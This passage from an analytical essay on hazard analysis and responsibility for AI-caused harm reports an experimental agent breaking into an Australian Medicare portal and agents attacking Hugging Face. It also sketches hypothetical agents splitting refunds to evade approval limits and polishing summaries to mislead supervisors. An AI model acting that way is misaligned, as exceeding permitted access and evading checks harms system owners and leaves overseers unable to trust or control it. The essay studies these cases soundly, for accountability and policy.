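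The results also depend on the analyst. Leveson and Thomas call their four kinds of unsafe action provably complete, but this only means that any unsafe action will belong to one of them, not that an analyst will think of it. Someone who never talked to the phone staff would have left store credit out of the diagram, and the rest of the analysis would have gone smoothly without it. Kroll and colleagues warn that a more detailed analysis makes it more tempting to treat the system as safe, although the analysis is valid only within its own frame. A company could check how much the results depend on the analyst by having two teams work separately and comparing their lists.

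### Controllers with plans of their own

Leveson and Thomas don't assume that anyone will follow instructions. Their analysis has to allow for pilots ignoring air traffic control, sometimes for good reasons, so it can accommodate an AI agent that breaks rules. It also works well for describing one thing that went wrong in July 2026. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to get round a check that OpenAI had never built, so their process model was wrong.

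It is less clear what to do about an agent that adapts to the safeguards. Suppose the shop's agent has learned in training to close cases quickly, and the supervisor takes a day to approve anything above £100. To refund £150 without waiting, the agent sends £90 and then £60. If the shop then applies the limit to each order, the agent might record part of the refund as a delivery charge. Each fix changes what the agent can gain from other actions, so the analysts have to start again.

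Such an agent can also create channels that aren't on the diagram. OpenAI's staff could have drawn every channel they intended the agents to have without including the message boards. An analyst might still have found the danger by asking what else a shared service could carry. But that means considering what an agent could do with its tools, including uses nobody intended, and the possibilities quickly become too many to list.

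The feedback may also be unreliable. If the supervisor judges the agent by summaries it writes, a strategic agent can make them look good. She would do better to check the payment company's records, which the agent can't edit. This is standard advice for dealing with embezzlers, and much of what protects a shop from a dishonest clerk should also help with a dishonest program. But a clerk works at human speed and usually alone, unlike the agents in the July attack.

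### Whether risk "from AI" is a separate question

Kroll and colleagues reject the questions many AI researchers ask about risk "from AI", whether they mean AI as a disaster in itself or the dangers of future inventions. They object mainly that these questions distract from how risk arises when components interact in real systems. They think AI safety should focus on harms that are happening now, often to people who were already worse off.

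They have a good case against treating the model as the whole danger, since the July attack also depended on how OpenAI ran its test. Khlaaf adds that making a system do what its owners intend is different from making it safe, because the intention may cause harm or leave something out. For example, the refund agent did just what the shop wanted and still paid people twice.

Yet Kroll and colleagues' own method needs an answer to the question they reject. In the fourth step of STPA, an analyst works out how a controller decides what to do. This is quick for a thermostat, but for an AI agent she has to know whether it tends to stop at a barrier or look for a way round, which she can learn only from research on the model. Kroll and colleagues could accept this, since they regard tests of components as necessary. They would then be objecting only to people who study the model and nothing else,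 which is a much more modest position than rejecting the question.

The objection to hypothetical inventions is also strange coming from safety engineering. Leveson and Thomas say that analysis is best begun before the design is settled, and they tell analysts to assume a worst-case environment. Engineers are expected to consider reactor meltdowns before one happens. It is reasonable to demand that people who worry about future AI describe the system they have in mind, including who runs it and what it can access. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* begins to do this with STPA.

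Researchers could investigate whether such worries draw attention away from present harms by tracking what regulators and companies spend their time and money on. Kroll and colleagues don't offer figures of that kind. The two concerns sometimes lead to the same work, since better incident reporting would help with both biased hospital software and agents that break into other companies.

Kroll and colleagues would have a stronger reason to set the question aside if different models caused about the same amount of harm in the same set-up. In AISI's July test, one model overstepped more often than another, which is weak evidence that the amount of harm differs between models.

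## Who answers when action is spread across people and machines

A hazard analysis can end with a dozen causes spread across two companies, a hospital and a piece of software. If a patient has died, the family will still want to know who will answer for it. Critics suspect that sociotechnical and actor-network writers can't tell them, because on these accounts everything involved had a part in it, which is roughly what Latour said about the gunman and his gun.

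### Winner's complaint

Langdon Winner made the best-known version of the charge in a 1993 article, "Upon Opening the Black Box and Finding It Empty". His main target was the *social construction of technology*, a school that explains an artefact's design by what different groups wanted from it. Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker, for example, had explained why low-wheeled bicycles replaced high-wheelers by looking at young racers, women and older riders. Winner thought much the same charge applied to Latour and Callon.

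He complained that these scholars explained where a technology came from but neglected what it did to people. They studied the groups that helped shape a design, so they missed the people excluded from it. They looked at each group's immediate interests and ignored the deeper economic and cultural forces that influence what anyone gets to decide. They also declined to say whether any of it was good or bad.

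In his 1980 essay on the politics of artefacts, Winner describes a tomato-harvesting machine that was developed by researchers at the University of California and that only large growers could afford. The number of growers fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and by the late 1970s the industry had lost an estimated 32,000 jobs. Winner did not think anyone had plotted against the pickers, but they had no say in the design. A study of how engineers, plant breeders and big growers settled on that design could be accurate and never mention the pickers.

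Winner's complaint is about what scholars chose to study, and it is fair to some of them. Callon closely follows how the scallop researchers lost influence but doesn't ask whether the fishermen were wrong to dredge. Researchers using these methods can still count the pickers, though, and Chen and Metcalf's question about who holds power over whom is close to what Winner wanted. A more serious objection would be that spreading action across people and things makes it impossible to hold anyone responsible.

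### Many hands

In a 1980 article about public officials, the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this difficulty the *problem of many hands*. So many officials contribute to what a government does that it is hard to say, even in principle, who is responsible for the result.

Suppose a patient dies because a night team missed an alert. The vendor had set a low threshold, which produced many false alarms. A manager had cut a post on the night shift, and a nurse had silenced the alerts to get through her round. Each can correctly say that their decision would have done no harm without the other two.

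This excuse is weaker than it sounds, because if all three decisions were needed to kill the patient, any one of the three people could have saved him by deciding differently. It works better where no single contribution matters, as when a thousand boats each leak a cupful of oil into a lake.

Thompson thought officials could still be held responsible despite the problem. He wanted to judge each of them by what they had contributed, what they knew, and whether they could have acted otherwise. The philosopher Robert Nozick had made a related point in 1974, writing that responsibility is not "a bucket in which less remains when some is apportioned out". The manager may be seriously at fault for cutting the post, and the nurse's fault does not reduce the manager's.

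Philosopher of technology Helen Nissenbaum argued in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996) that computers make it even harder to hold anyone accountable. Many people contribute to a program, they come to regard bugs as normal, sellers disclaim liability, and everyone can blame the machine. One of her cases was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave at least six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. Its software was faulty, and its makers had removed hardware, present in earlier models, that would have caught the fault. They also told hospitals that such overdoses were impossible.

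### The nearest human

Even when action is spread across people and machines, one person sometimes gets nearly all the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls that person's position a *moral crumple zone*. In Elish's cases, the human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

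One of them is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A relief valve stuck open, and cooling water escaped for more than two hours. A light on the control panel had gone out when the system sent the signal to close the valve, and the operators took this to mean that it had closed. No instrument directly showed how much water covered the core. The available readings suggested that there was too much, so the operators cut back the emergency supply, and part of the core melted.

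Much of the early blame fell on the operators. A presidential commission agreed that they had turned a minor fault into a serious accident, but it also criticised their training, written procedures and the design of the control room. Operators at an Ohio plant had made a similar mistake with the same kind of valve eighteen months earlier, and nobody had clearly warned the Pennsylvania crew.

Elish needed a sociotechnical analysis of the panel, the training and the press coverage to show how little control the operators had. That analysis helped her identify misplaced blame, but her conclusion also depends on the moral premise that blame should follow control, which no description of a control room can establish.

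### Boundaries and loops

Barad's rule that researchers are responsible for their "cuts", or the boundaries they draw, is shared by Suchman and also applies to accident inquiries. An investigator who writes "operator error" has drawn a boundary between the human and the machine. In the case of the missed alert, she will find a careless nurse if she starts her inquiry when the alert sounded, and a careless vendor if she starts on the day the vendor chose the threshold. She chooses where to draw the boundary, so people can reasonably ask why she drew it there and who benefits.

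But answering for where a boundary is drawn is different from answering for a death. The rule also gives no way to tell which boundary is fair, so anyone who thinks the nurse has been treated unjustly still has to rely on Elish's premise about control. Still, Barad and Suchman clearly think someone can be held to account when agency is distributed. It would be odd for Suchman to have campaigned for years against autonomous weapons if she thought otherwise.

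AI agents that act on people's behalf make it even harder to say who is responsible. In a 2025 essay on what he calls *Homo agenticus*, Paul Leonardi argues that agency now moves in loops between people and their agents, and that responsibility moves with it instead of staying with whoever gave the first instruction. For example, a manager might ask an agent to find suppliers and approve its choices from a short summary. If the agent treats each approval as a preference and offers more of the same, then by the third month neither of them is choosing suppliers the way a buyer used to.

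People in this position do talk as if responsibility "circulates", since the manager can say that the agent chose and the vendor can say that the manager approved. But Archer's point about time applies here too, because the manager stopped reading the full reports on one day and somebody gave the agent permission to place orders on another. The law can also keep responsibility with one party while the work passes among several, as it often does when an employee acts for a company.

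### Cause, blame and payment

Much of this debate conflates the questions of what caused a harm, who is to blame for it, and who must pay for it or put it right. Blame depends on what people knew and could have done.

In *Rylands v Fletcher*, a nineteenth-century English case, the questions of what caused the damage, who was to blame and who had to pay had three different answers. John Rylands, a Lancashire mill owner, hired contractors to build a reservoir. They found old mine shafts under the site and failed to seal them. In December 1860 the water burst through the shafts and flooded a nearby coal mine that Thomas Fletcher was working. The causes included the reservoir, the shafts that earlier miners had dug, the contractors' carelessness, and Fletcher's own tunnels, which had broken into the old workings. The contractors were to blame, but the courts made Rylands pay, even though he had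 hired competent people and knew nothing about the shafts. They held that somebody who brings onto his land a thing likely to do damage if it escapes keeps it there at his own risk.

Lawyers call this *strict liability*, meaning that a person has to pay even if they weren't at fault. It requires some causal link between the harm and something the defendant owned or did, but a court doesn't have to divide the harm among all its causes. This matters because there may be no correct division where causes multiply, as the invented clinics showed. The answers to the three questions also add up differently. Several people can each be fully to blame for one flood, but Fletcher was owed compensation for his flooded mine only once.

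People can accept that an arrangement of people and machines caused a harm and still make one company pay for it. Viewing AI as an agent doesn't settle who should pay either. In many places, a dog's owner has to pay when it bites someone, even though the dog has aims the owner never gave it.

The question of who was responsible again drew different answers in 2018, when one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Arizona. Federal investigators found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but never correctly identified her as a pedestrian. Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking, and the safety driver was looking at her phone. Uber soon settled with members of Herzberg's family. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company, and in 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment. She seems an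 imperfect example of Elish's crumple zone, because she could have watched the road.

A company that is strictly liable for every escape may give up tests worth running, or it may pay and carry on as before. Compensation also doesn't oblige anyone to explain what happened, which is partly why Nissenbaum, who favoured strict liability for software, wanted to keep liability separate from accountability.

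### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a website belonging to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance. OpenAI had asked an experimental internal model to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria, according to Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026). When the agent had trouble finding the figures, it tried and failed to get non-public data from another agency. It then found a way to make the server for Medicare's statistics portal carry out its instructions without a password.

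The portal held aggregate statistics, and OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent saw any patient's records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, calling the impact "relatively minor". The hack may still have been the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

Emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament on 23 November show how slowly news of the breach travelled. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives the sequence of events in Australian time. The breach happened early on 19 June, when it was still 18 June in California.

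| Date in 2026 | Who learned of the breach |
|---|---|
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team |
| 11 September | Services Australia's cybersecurity staff, from an email OpenAI sent the day before |
| 15 September | The Australian Signals Directorate, a digital intelligence agency |
| 17 September | Advisers to the minister for government services |
| 19 September | The offices of the prime minister and other ministers; the AI Safety Institute |
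| 24 September | The public |

OpenAI found the breach only because the Hugging Face attack had led it to review old test runs. It then waited at least 29 days before telling anyone in Australia. Altman met Marles in person during that time, on 1 September, and critics later faulted OpenAI for not raising the breach at the meeting, as HotNews.ro's *Ironia OpenAI* reported, citing The Guardian. OpenAI eventually emailed an address for tip-offs from the public, which staff checked once a day.

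The government was also slow. Services Australia rated the incident "low" in impact, and the news took nine days to get from its inbox to the prime minister's office. But OpenAI was responsible for most of the wait after 12 August. The portal stayed online until the evening of 15 September, so for about a month OpenAI knew of a security hole in a government server and the server's owner did not. During that time, anyone else who found the hole could have used it too, with or without AI.

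### What the October hearing established

A parliamentary committee on AI considered the breach in Sydney on 6 October. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Altman declined to appear and sent Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer. Kwon began with an apology and said that the breach should not have happened and that OpenAI should have told the people affected much sooner.

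He gave two reasons for the delay. One, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, was that the company wanted to understand more of the facts first. This defence is weaker because the facts in the email did not hold up. In it, OpenAI said it had found no evidence of the model accessing credentials, but in late September, Anews' summary of the company's apology listed credentials among the things the model had accessed. OpenAI could have sent an incomplete warning in August and corrected it later, which Kwon said it would now do.

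The other reason bears more directly on Barad and Suchman's argument. Asked why OpenAI had not gone straight to ministers, Kwon said that "people were thinking about this as a technical situation" and that they therefore wanted to contact technical staff. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* also reports that he admitted this was a mistake. Somebody at OpenAI had distinguished between a server fault and a matter for a government, and that distinction determined who heard about the incident.

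Kwon also agreed that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email. Services Australia's systems had failed to notice the intruder, so the public depended on OpenAI's willingness to report itself, which no law required. OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged that they could choose whether to report breaches and said they would welcome a legal duty to do so, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

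At the hearing, a committee member asked whether AI had written the email, and Kwon said he didn't think so but would check. HotNews.ro, again citing The Guardian, later reported that OpenAI's legal and security teams had used AI for parts of the wording, and that people had reviewed the final text and sent it. In this small case of action spread across people and machines, the people who sent the email are clearly responsible for it, because they could read it first and could have sent it somewhere better.

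Responsibility is harder to assign for the breach than for the delay. The causes of the breach include the model's persistence, a question it could not easily answer from public data, the absence of the safeguards that OpenAI puts on its public models, and a flaw in an old government system. OpenAI chose to give the agent internet access under those conditions, which is a strong reason to blame it. How much it should have foreseen is less clear, because its best-known incidents came later. The people involved in the delay knew what had happened and decided how to respond, so the breach's many causes do not excuse them.

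Elish's idea doesn't fit this case very well. Nobody was supervising the agent closely enough to serve as a crumple zone, and most of the criticism went to the company. The greater risk was that people would blame the machine, as Nissenbaum had warned. In its press release, the Australian government described "a rogue AI agent" that had "infiltrated" its websites. This wording makes the agent sound like an employee who had gone bad, but OpenAI was running it as an experiment.

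### What followed

Australian police did not open a criminal investigation. They had received no formal report of a crime and saw no need for further action, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. A prosecution would probably have been difficult. Australia's offence of unauthorised access to restricted data requires the accused to have intended the access and known that it was unauthorised, and perhaps none of the many people involved at OpenAI did. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese did not directly answer when a reporter asked whether the company had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law.

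The government had already asked officials whether current offences, liabilities and penalties were sufficient, in the *Terms of Reference* that the prime minister's department (PM&C) issued for a rapid review on 24 September. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations but did not publish the review's findings. Albanese promised an AI safety regulator that could impose significant penalties, under a law he plans to introduce in 2027.

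He also presented mandatory reporting as settled. The recommendation, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), is only that the government "consider" it.

The review also suggested a "failure to prevent" offence. A company would commit it if it was responsible for developing a model that "engages in harmful conduct" and did not take reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Britain has had a similar offence for bribery since 2011. A company can be guilty if someone acting for it paid a bribe, unless it had adequate procedures to prevent this, and prosecutors don't have to find a guilty director. The proposed offence deals directly with the problem of many hands, while describing the model as the one that acts.

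This would not be strict liability, because a company that had taken reasonable steps would be innocent. It also does not settle who pays. OpenAI pledged technical support to the agencies affected, but Services Australia's staff had to investigate the breach, take the portal down and start repairing its code. A rule like the one in *Rylands* would have let the agency claim those costs without proving carelessness, if courts had been willing to treat an AI agent like the escaping water in that case. Australia's High Court absorbed that rule into the ordinary law of negligence in 1994, so parliament would have to create a new one.

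The AI researcher Toby Walsh told The Guardian that AI companies are too rich for fines to hurt and that the people in charge should be criminally liable. That would put blame on named individuals, which the proposed offence avoids, and a court would have to find out what each of them knew. For the company's offence, a court would instead have to decide what counted as reasonable steps in June 2026. It could ask whether OpenAI should have blocked the agent's access to outside servers or had someone watching, and how likely either measure was to work.
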